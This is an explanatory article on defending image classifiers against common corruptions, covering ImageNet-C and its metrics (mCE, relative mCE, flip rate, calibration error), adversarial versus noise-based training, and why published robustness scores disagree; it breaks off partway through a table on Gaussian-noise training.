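# Data augmentation and adversarial training as defences of image classifiers against common corruptions

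## Why classifiers fail on corrupted images

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "frog", "school bus" or "stop sign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which choose a category through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled photographs sets the adjustable numbers used in those steps, called parameters. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Classifiers trained on it do well on new photographs of the same kind, but much worse when grain, blur or snow is added to those photographs.

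A common corruption is a change to an image that arises in ordinary use and that nobody designed to mislead a classifier. Examples include sensor noise in a dim room, blur from a moving camera, frost on a lens, and artefacts of heavy JPEG compression. Data augmentation and adversarial training are the two main ways of training a classifier to withstand such changes.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) apply 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities, to make the test set ImageNet-C. They illustrate the severities with a photograph of a frog under impulse noise, the scattering of stray pixels that bit errors can cause, and describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing".

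Accuracy can fall steeply as a corruption becomes more severe. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) tests a baseline called DeiT-S, a small network of the now common transformer type, on 100 of the ImageNet categories. Under Gaussian noise, the fine grain typical of low light, DeiT-S classifies 74.3% of images correctly at severity 1, then 69.1%, 57.2%, 38.3% and 16.1% at severities 2 to 5, and each drop is larger than the last. Added brightness reduces accuracy far less, from 78.8% at severity 1 to 65.5% at severity 5.

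*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reported that the modern classifiers of the time had an error rate of 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test set and 64% on ImageNet-C, a result that prompted much of the work on defences. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that accuracy often fell by 30–40% between clean and naturally degraded images.

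Larger models have improved on those older results, but corruption still lowers their accuracy. The plant-disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* (2026) scores 99.57% on clean photographs of leaves, 67.33% at the third of five noise levels and 20.16% at the fifth. Even the large general-purpose models in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) lose accuracy, by 9.4% on ImageNet when images look as if they were taken through frosted glass.

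People recognise corrupted images better than classifiers do, which shows that the images often still hold enough information. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three well-known networks on the same distorted pictures from 16 categories, showing people each picture for a fifth of a second. People did better on nearly all of the twelve distortions. Under strong uniform noise, one network, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" almost regardless of the picture. The gap has since narrowed. According to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), networks trained on at least 14 million images come near human robustness overall, though none comes close on blur.

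### How a classifier learns

For each picture a classifier produces a probability for every category, and its answer is the category with the highest one. Training needs a single number that measures how wrong those probabilities are. That number is the loss. In the usual version it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

$$J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

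Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the parameters. The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01. The training program takes a small batch of images, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, changes each parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats this with the next batch.

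This procedure does not constrain a classifier's answers on images unlike the training set. ImageNet's photographs are also of unusually good quality. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, point out that they come from Flickr, where people upload their better shots, and that the standard test images come from the same source. A high test score is therefore little evidence of how a classifier will handle blurry images. *AgroVisNet* has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its makers photographed the leaves under controlled light, and their classifier tolerates compression and mild blur but fails badly under strong noise and large changes of exposure.

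For the blurs they tested, Vasiljevic and colleagues largely ruled out two explanations other than missing training examples: that blur destroys the information a classifier needs, and that the network's design is at fault. On a set of heavily defocused images, the network VGG-16 had the right label among its top five predictions 61.57% of the time. Sharpening the images first, with exact knowledge of the blur, raised this to 87.00% but took about four minutes per image. Training the network for three more passes on a mixture of sharp and defocused photographs gave 87.15% without sharpening.

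Texture bias is the best-known explanation of what goes wrong inside the network, though no explanation is settled. People shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant say "cat", while ImageNet-trained networks tend to classify it as an elephant. A classifier that relies on fine surface detail should become less accurate when noise or blur alters that detail. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the balance of coarse and fine patterns in an image. But *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites large-scale evaluations in which several assumptions of this kind did not hold, so texture bias is better treated as a partial explanation than as a basis for designing defences.

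Data augmentation directly addresses the shortage of examples. Before an image enters a training batch, the program alters it at random and keeps the label, since a frog flipped left to right is still a frog. The training program then lowers $J(\theta, t(x), y)$ for a randomly drawn alteration $t$, instead of $J(\theta, x, y)$. The network and the loss need not change. Flipping and cropping have long been routine, and methods aimed at corruptions use stronger or more varied alterations.

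### Perturbations made to cause errors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a particular classifier err. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could construct a hardly visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. The perturbation is found by keeping the network's parameters fixed and changing the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images.

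Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. On ImageNet, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change GoogLeNet's classification.

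Goodfellow and colleagues explain that tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a classifier because they add up across pixels. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies $n$ pixel values by weights of average size $m$ and adds up the results. If every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so imperceptible changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, so most of the effect cancels.

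In papers on adversarial attacks, a "targeted" attack forces a wrong answer chosen in advance, as when a change of at most 1% per pixel makes a standard ResNet-50 network label a picture of bananas a crocodile. An untargeted attack only has to produce some wrong answer. People sometimes call any adversarial perturbation "targeted" because it is fitted to a classifier. Both kinds of attack remain a problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) supports the claim in its title with a theoretical result.

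Adversarial training uses these perturbations as training material. At each step the program perturbs the images so as to raise the current model's loss as much as a size limit allows, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed images equal weight:

$$\tilde{J} = \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x + \eta, y)$$

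Since $\eta$ depends on the parameters, the program has to recompute it as the model changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training cut a network's error under Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The researchers call adversarial training a form of augmentation, but one that uses inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally, whereas ordinary augmentation uses changes that people expect to meet in practice.

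### Average case and worst case

"Robustness" can therefore mean two quite different things, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote both down. Let $f$ be the classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the source of test images $x$ with labels $y$, and $C$ a set of corruptions $c$, weighted roughly by how often each occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

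Corruption robustness is the share of corrupted test images that a classifier labels correctly, averaged over corruptions. The choice of corruption $c$, such as snow, does not depend on the classifier.

Adversarial robustness is often written as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $b$ the size limit, or perturbation radius, which most papers call epsilon. The subscript $p$ names the way of measuring size. With $p = \infty$ the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value, and with $p = 2$ to the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. The average has become a minimum, so only the most damaging $\delta$ counts. (Read to the letter, the formula picks one $\delta$ for all images at once. Attacks in practice fit a separate one to each image, which is harder on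 the classifier.)

Classifiers can be far more vulnerable to small adversarial changes than to heavy random noise. In an early experiment, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the noisy digits, but classification accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

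Recognising a street sign in a rare snowfall, an example from Drenkow and colleagues, calls for average-case robustness, while resisting someone who alters the sign's image to mislead a particular car's software calls for worst-case robustness. A classifier that withstands every perturbation within a given radius is not guaranteed to withstand corruptions, because severe blur or snowfall changes an image far more than the usual radii allow. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether adversarial training helps against corruptions.

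### Why training on one corruption disappoints

If classifiers fail because the training set lacks corrupted images, the obvious remedy is to add noisy or blurred ones. This works well for the type of corruption added, but less well for other types.

Vasiljevic and colleagues trained VGG-16 further on several mixtures of sharp and blurred photographs and tested each network on several blurs. The table gives the percentage of test images whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

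| Test images | No blur in training | Sharp and defocused (four radii) | Heavily defocused only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88 | 90.59 | 16.10 | 90.56 |
| Heavy defocus | 60.97 | 87.01 | 88.43 | 82.36 |
| Camera shake | 69.02 | 80.78 | 60.52 | 88.84 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.32 | 80.66 | 28.02 | 88.52 |

Training on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur, and training on heavy defocus alone severely reduced accuracy on sharp images. Later papers, including *AugMix*, cite this work as evidence that training on some blurs can fail to improve accuracy on others. That was the case for defocus training and motion blur, but the results overall are more mixed. Training on either defocus or camera shake considerably improved accuracy on the other, and training on camera shake also improved accuracy on motion blur.

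Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images in 16 categories, where guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Each network was more accurate than people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, stayed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people. When they trained a network on eight kinds of image but left out one kind of noise, its accuracy on that noise was 11–14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

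The uniform-noise test was harder than noise alone would make it, because the images were also grey and had only 30% of their normal contrast. The network trained on all the other distortions had been shown only one distortion per image, so the combination may explain part of the failure. Even so, training on a variety of distortions did not make the network robust to distortions in general.

A small recent experiment on a newer type of network, the vision transformer, agrees with the older results. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred photographs. Its accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but its accuracy on noisy images hardly changed. Training on noise likewise hardly improved accuracy on blurred images. They call this "adversarial" training,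 but Gaussian blur and noise are common corruptions and were not optimised against the model. The experiment used only two corruptions and 1,000 test images, so it adds only a little to the earlier evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues interpret such failures as memorisation, in which the network learns the particular statistics of the corruption in its training set and fails on a new corruption because its statistics differ. This does not always hold, since later work found that training on carefully tuned noise also helps with other corruptions. Still, nobody can list every corruption a camera will meet, so the aim is accuracy on corruptions that were absent from training. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the corruptions in their test set, because a good score would then show only that the network can handle corruptions it was trained on.

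### The two families of defence

Augmentation methods try to make a classifier robust to corruptions by training it on varied images. AugMix, the best known, blends several randomly altered copies of each image and penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. The alterations don't include noise or blur, and the method adds little computation. Adversarial training uses images altered in the ways to which the current model is most sensitive, in the hope that reducing this sensitivity will also help it withstand noise or frost. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it tends to lengthen training about tenfold and substantially lower accuracy on clean images. Anyone training a classifier for imperfect images has to choose between the two methods and decide how much clean accuracy and computing time to give up. They also have to set the method's strength,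 which is how far the alterations may distort an image in augmentation and the size of the perturbation radius in adversarial training.

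## Measuring corruption robustness

ImageNet-C is the usual test for comparing defences against common corruptions. Its scores are often hard to compare across papers because researchers have computed them from different image files and against different baselines. The standard ResNet-50 scores 3.9 points worse in one well-known paper than in another, a difference as large as the improvement from some defences.

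### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are separate from the training set. With 15 corruptions at five severities, every photograph appears in 75 versions. (Some older papers cite the benchmark under the title of its first version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018).) The corruptions fall into four groups:

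- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise, which arises because light arrives in discrete particles, and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion, and the zoom blur of a camera moving fast towards an object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog, and brightness, which changes with daylight.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic transformations that stretch or squeeze small regions, pixelation from enlarging a small image, and JPEG compression.

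A severity is a setting in the program that applies the corruption. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) lists the five settings for Gaussian noise as standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Where possible, the programs also add random variation within a severity, so that each image gets its own fog cloud, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG compression, which turned out to have a very large effect on some scores.

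Testing on all 75 versions takes a lot of computing, so many experiments use smaller sets. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same kinds of corruption to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These images are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. Tiny ImageNet-C does the same for a reduced version of ImageNet. Software generates all these corruptions, and researchers have since added more corruption sets and tests on real photographs.

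### What a model may train on

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions but allow any other training data, other distortions such as uniform noise, and ordinary cropping and mirroring. They ask anyone who trains on a test corruption to state this clearly.

Researchers can easily train a network on the test corruptions by accident. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAugment, a ready-made collection of image alterations. They did not know at the time that it changes brightness and contrast, which are two of the test corruptions. They still used the results to compare their own networks, but warned against comparing them with results in other papers.

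In other cases, whether a test corruption counts as part of the training is a matter of judgement. Rusak and colleagues point out that AugMix's posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels, produces images that look rather like JPEG-compressed ones. They put a score in brackets whenever they count the test corruption as part of the training, which is a good practice to copy.

A researcher can also inflate a score without training on the test corruptions, by trying many settings and keeping the ones that suit those 15. To prevent this, Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four validation corruptions for tuning, one for each group. Speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter, Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker. Rusak and colleagues trained one of their networks on speckle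 noise. This technically follows the rule, but speckle noise is no longer an unseen corruption for tuning that network.

### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) adds up the errors at the five severities to give a total, $T_c^f$, and divides it by the same total for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

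$$T_c^f = E_{1,c}^f + E_{2,c}^f + \dots + E_{5,c}^f, \qquad \mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{T_c^f}{T_c^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

Papers usually multiply both by 100, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to correct for differences in difficulty between corruptions, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work. The table gives AlexNet's average error on each corruption, along with their results for ResNet-50. The last column gives the relative corruption error, which compares how much accuracy each network loses.

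| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
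| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

An mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 does not mean that it misclassifies 76.7% of corrupted images. Multiplying each CE by AlexNet's error on that corruption gives ResNet-50's error rate, for example $0.57 \times 56.5 \approx 32\%$ on brightness and $0.83 \times 92.3 \approx 77\%$ on impulse noise. ResNet-50's average error over all 15 corruptions is about 61%, or a corruption accuracy of 39%, compared with an average error of 78.9% for AlexNet.

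Because the divisors differ, reducing the error by one percentage point lowers the mCE more for some corruptions than for others. On brightness, this reduction lowers the CE by $100/56.5 = 1.77$ and the mCE by 0.118. These decreases are 1.6 times as large as those on impulse noise, where the CE falls by $100/92.3 = 1.08$ and the mCE by 0.072.

As a result, mCE and corruption accuracy can rank two models differently. Suppose model A is this ResNet-50 with 5 points less error on brightness, and model B is the same ResNet-50 with 6 points less error on impulse noise.

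| | Gain in corruption accuracy | Fall in mCE | New mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (brightness) | $5/15 = 0.33$ | $5 \times 0.118 = 0.59$ | 76.1 |
| Model B (impulse noise) | $6/15 = 0.40$ | $6 \times 0.072 = 0.43$ | 76.3 |

B classifies more corrupted images correctly, yet A has the better mCE. mCE gives extra weight to the corruptions that AlexNet, a network from 2012, handled relatively well, and there is no reason to think a given camera will meet these most often. Corruption accuracy weights all 15 corruptions equally, which is just as arbitrary but easier to understand. The 2026 papers on AgroVisNet and on foveation-guided token selection leave AlexNet out and report plain accuracy at each level of corruption. Rusak and colleagues use corruption accuracy as their main measure and put mCE in an appendix.

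### Why there is also a relative mCE

A network can improve its mCE just by becoming better at classifying images in general. To separate that from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error on clean images before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

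The relative mCE is the average relative CE over the 15 corruptions. JPEG compression shows how CE and relative CE can differ. It raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 60.7%, or by 17 points, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 47%, or by 23 points. ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors than AlexNet on the compressed images, so its CE is 77, but its error rises more, so its relative CE is 132.

Over all corruptions ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better network designs had made classifiers more accurate without making them more robust in this sense. The pattern did not hold for some newer designs in the same study:

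| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so better accuracy on clean images can't explain its lower mCE.

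Relative mCE is useful only alongside clean accuracy. A classifier that guessed at random would lose no accuracy under corruption and score a perfect 0. A defence that lowers clean accuracy can also score well because it leaves less accuracy to lose.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

A classifier that labels one frame of a video "toucan" and the next, almost identical frame "pelican" is unreliable even if its average accuracy is acceptable. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P to measure this instability. Each sequence in ImageNet-P has more than 30 frames and is made by applying one of ten mild perturbations to one validation photograph: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt or scale. In a translation sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame.

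The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames between which the prediction changes. A set of $m$ sequences with $n$ frames each has $m(n-1)$ pairs of neighbouring frames. If classifier $f$ changes its prediction in $D_p^f$ of those pairs under perturbation $p$, then

$$\mathrm{FP}_p^f = \frac{D_p^f}{m(n-1)}$$

In noise sequences, each frame after the first is the original photograph with fresh noise, so it is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame.

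A classifier's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten perturbations. When the scale changed gradually, ResNet-18 changed its prediction in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames and AlexNet in 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate for scale is $15.6/23.5 = 66\%$.

The flip rate ignores whether predictions are correct, so a classifier that gave the same wrong answer to every frame would score 0. It can also rank classifiers differently from mCE. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mFR (66.9 against 72.8). The top-5 distance measures how much the network's list of five best guesses changes from frame to frame. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, slightly improved VGG-19's flip rate (from 66.9 to 65.1) but worsened its top-5 distance (from 78.6 to 80.5).

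### Calibration error

A classifier that misclassifies a foggy image does less harm if its confidence is low, because a person or another system can then step in. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct.

To estimate the error, Hendrycks and colleagues, in the AugMix paper, sort the $n$ test predictions by confidence and divide them into $b$ bins of 100. They then compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

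$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\left(\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\right)^2}$$

Here $|B_i|$ is the number of predictions in bin $i$. RMS stands for root mean square: squaring makes large gaps count more than small ones. Take a made-up test with 300 predictions:

| Bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 least confident | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
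| Middle 100 | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| 100 most confident | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The calibration error is $\sqrt{(25 + 81 + 225)/3} = 10.5$ points. The plain average of the three gaps is 9.7 points. Other researchers use 15 equal-width confidence bins, which can give a different result for the same predictions, so a paper should state its method.

Corruption reduces accuracy and makes calibration much worse. Across four networks with standard training, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 5.7% on CIFAR-10 and 23.0% on CIFAR-10-C. Low calibration error does not guarantee accuracy, however, because a classifier that guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence is almost perfectly calibrated.

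### Why published scores disagree

What looks like the same network can score quite differently in different papers. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) adds a third set of figures to those in the benchmark and AugMix papers. Stylized ImageNet, also in the table, is a training method that repaints photographs in the style of other images so that the network relies less on texture.

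| ResNet-50 trained on | Source | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Dietterich | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| ImageNet | Lopes and colleagues | 23.6 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and colleagues | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| Stylized and ordinary ImageNet | Hendrycks and Dietterich | – | 69.3 |
| Stylized and ordinary ImageNet | Hendrycks and colleagues | 27.2 | 73.3 |
| Same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | Lopes and colleagues | 23.3 | 73.8 |

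These differences can easily lead to wrong conclusions. AugMix's mCE of 68.4 in its own paper looks barely better than the 69.3 that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for Stylized ImageNet, but the gap within the AugMix paper is 4.9 points. AugMix's advantage is real, since Rusak and colleagues tested both models themselves and found corruption accuracies of 48.3% for AugMix and 45.2% for Stylized ImageNet. Comparing results across papers can just as easily exaggerate an improvement. A new method with an mCE of 76 would seem to beat the standard ResNet-50 by 4.6 points if the baseline were 80.6, but by only 0.7 if it were 76.7.

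**JPEG files or corruption in memory.** File compression is the best-documented cause of such differences. Researchers can download the released JPEG files, or run the corruption programs themselves and feed the images straight to the network. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares the two methods on two versions of the Inception v3 network, one with standard training and one trained on Gaussian noise. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

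| Test corruption | Standard, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Standard, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |

Noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 percentage points when the noise was added in memory, but by less than 4 on the JPEG files. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of the images in memory and 10% from the files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Ford and colleagues attribute the drop to compression artefacts. Their overall averages for the two conditions are not comparable because software problems prevented them from testing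 motion blur, snow and frost in memory.

Lopes and colleagues give both kinds of score for Patch Gaussian, their method of adding noise to a square patch of each training image. On the released files, it reduces a ResNet-50's mCE by 5%, from 75.3 to 71.4. On uncompressed images, it reduces the error by 13%. Part of that difference may come from the choice of corruptions, since the uncompressed test has only 12, which gives noise more weight. The uncompressed score also uses a different divisor, the errors of their own standard ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian's 87.2 is therefore an improvement on a baseline of 100 and can't be compared with the mCE scores on the released files.

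File compression probably does not explain why the standard ResNet-50 scores 76.7 in one paper and 80.6 in another. The 76.7 comes from the JPEG files, which were the harder version in Ford and colleagues' tests. The two ResNet-50s also have nearly the same CE on all three kinds of noise. The AugMix paper's version is worse mainly on fog (by 9 points), snow, brightness and contrast (8 each), and defocus blur (7).

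Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the difference. Fischer and Alemi mention that papers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C (the steps that turn a photograph into a corrupted input of the right size). They took their test images and AlexNet divisors from another team's earlier paper.

The accuracy figures support a difference in pipelines. If the AugMix paper used the published AlexNet errors, its CEs correspond to a corruption accuracy of about 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and 46% for AugMix. Rusak and colleagues got 39.2% and 48.3% on the released files. They tested AugMix with its officially published weights, and its clean accuracy was nearly the same as in the AugMix paper (77.5% against 77.6%). Because clean accuracy barely changed while corruption accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher for both models, the test images are a more likely cause than the training.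 This inference would fail if the published weights came from a different training run than the paper's results.

Two networks with the same name may have been trained for different lengths of time or on different schedules. Lopes and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 scores 1.4 points better than Hendrycks and Dietterich's on the released files, and its clean error is slightly lower. Differences of about that size may therefore come from the training recipe.

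For Stylized ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues changed the style transfer settings and found that this lowered the mCE by 0.6%, so this change cannot explain why their score is 4 points higher than the benchmark paper's. Their version also makes more errors on clean images than the published model that Rusak and colleagues tested (27.2% against 25.4%), which suggests that the training differed in other ways too. The version in Lopes and colleagues' table is another model, given a final round of training on ordinary photographs that improves clean accuracy.

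On the CIFAR sets, even the way the score is calculated varies. Hendrycks and colleagues report the plain average error on CIFAR-10-C, such as 26.9% for a standard Wide ResNet. Lopes and colleagues divide their error by that of their own baseline, which therefore scores 1.000. Fischer and Alemi report an mCE of 61.2 for one of their networks, relative to a baseline from another paper. These scores are not directly comparable.

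### How to report a result

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. **Train your own baseline.** Use the same network, data, schedule and number of epochs (passes through the training set) as for the defence, and change only the defence. Lopes and colleagues did this when they combined Patch Gaussian with AutoAugment, training both the combination and the AutoAugment baseline for 180 epochs.
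2. **Tune on the validation corruptions, then test once.** List every alteration used in training, and mark scores where one of them overlaps with a test corruption.
3. **Test every model on the same images.** The released JPEG files are the best default, and Rusak and colleagues chose them for reproducibility. For a defence that involves noise, add a test in memory and label it clearly. If a competing method has public weights, run them through the same test instead of copying a score.
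4. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** A seed sets the random starting values and the order of the images, and results vary with it. None of the mCE figures above comes with a spread across training runs. In the AugMix paper, Stylized ImageNet has an mCE of 73.3 and a change of network design called MaxBlur pooling has 73.4, a difference far too small to rank them on one run each.
5. **Give clean accuracy, corruption accuracy and mCE together.** State which AlexNet errors the mCE uses. Add flip rate or calibration error if steady predictions or trustworthy confidence matter for the application.
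6. **Print the result for each corruption.** An average can hide a defence that works on only one group. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained on several strengths of Gaussian noise had a higher corruption accuracy than AugMix, 49.2% against 48.3%. Without the three noise corruptions it had 45.2% and AugMix 50.4%.

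## Training on noise, and why it helps some corruptions and harms others

Training on Gaussian noise should be the first defence tried, and more elaborate methods should have to improve on it. It takes a few lines of code, and once Rusak and colleagues had tuned it, it matched or beat almost every published defence for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

For every pixel value, the training program draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, adds it, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training then lowers the usual loss, averaged over images and noise:

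$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[J\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\ y\big)\right]$$

The formula does not specify how strong the noise should be, how many images should stay clean, or whether to start from a trained network or from scratch. The results depend heavily on these choices.

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for 30 to 90 epochs. Training from random initial weights for 120 epochs gave worse results. They added noise to only half the images in each batch to preserve accuracy on clean images. They tried nine values of $\sigma$ and found that about 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38).

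The table gives accuracy in per cent on the released JPEG files. The last column matters most, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Without the 3 noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, five weaker levels | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
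| Speckle noise | – | 46.4 | about 44.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 |

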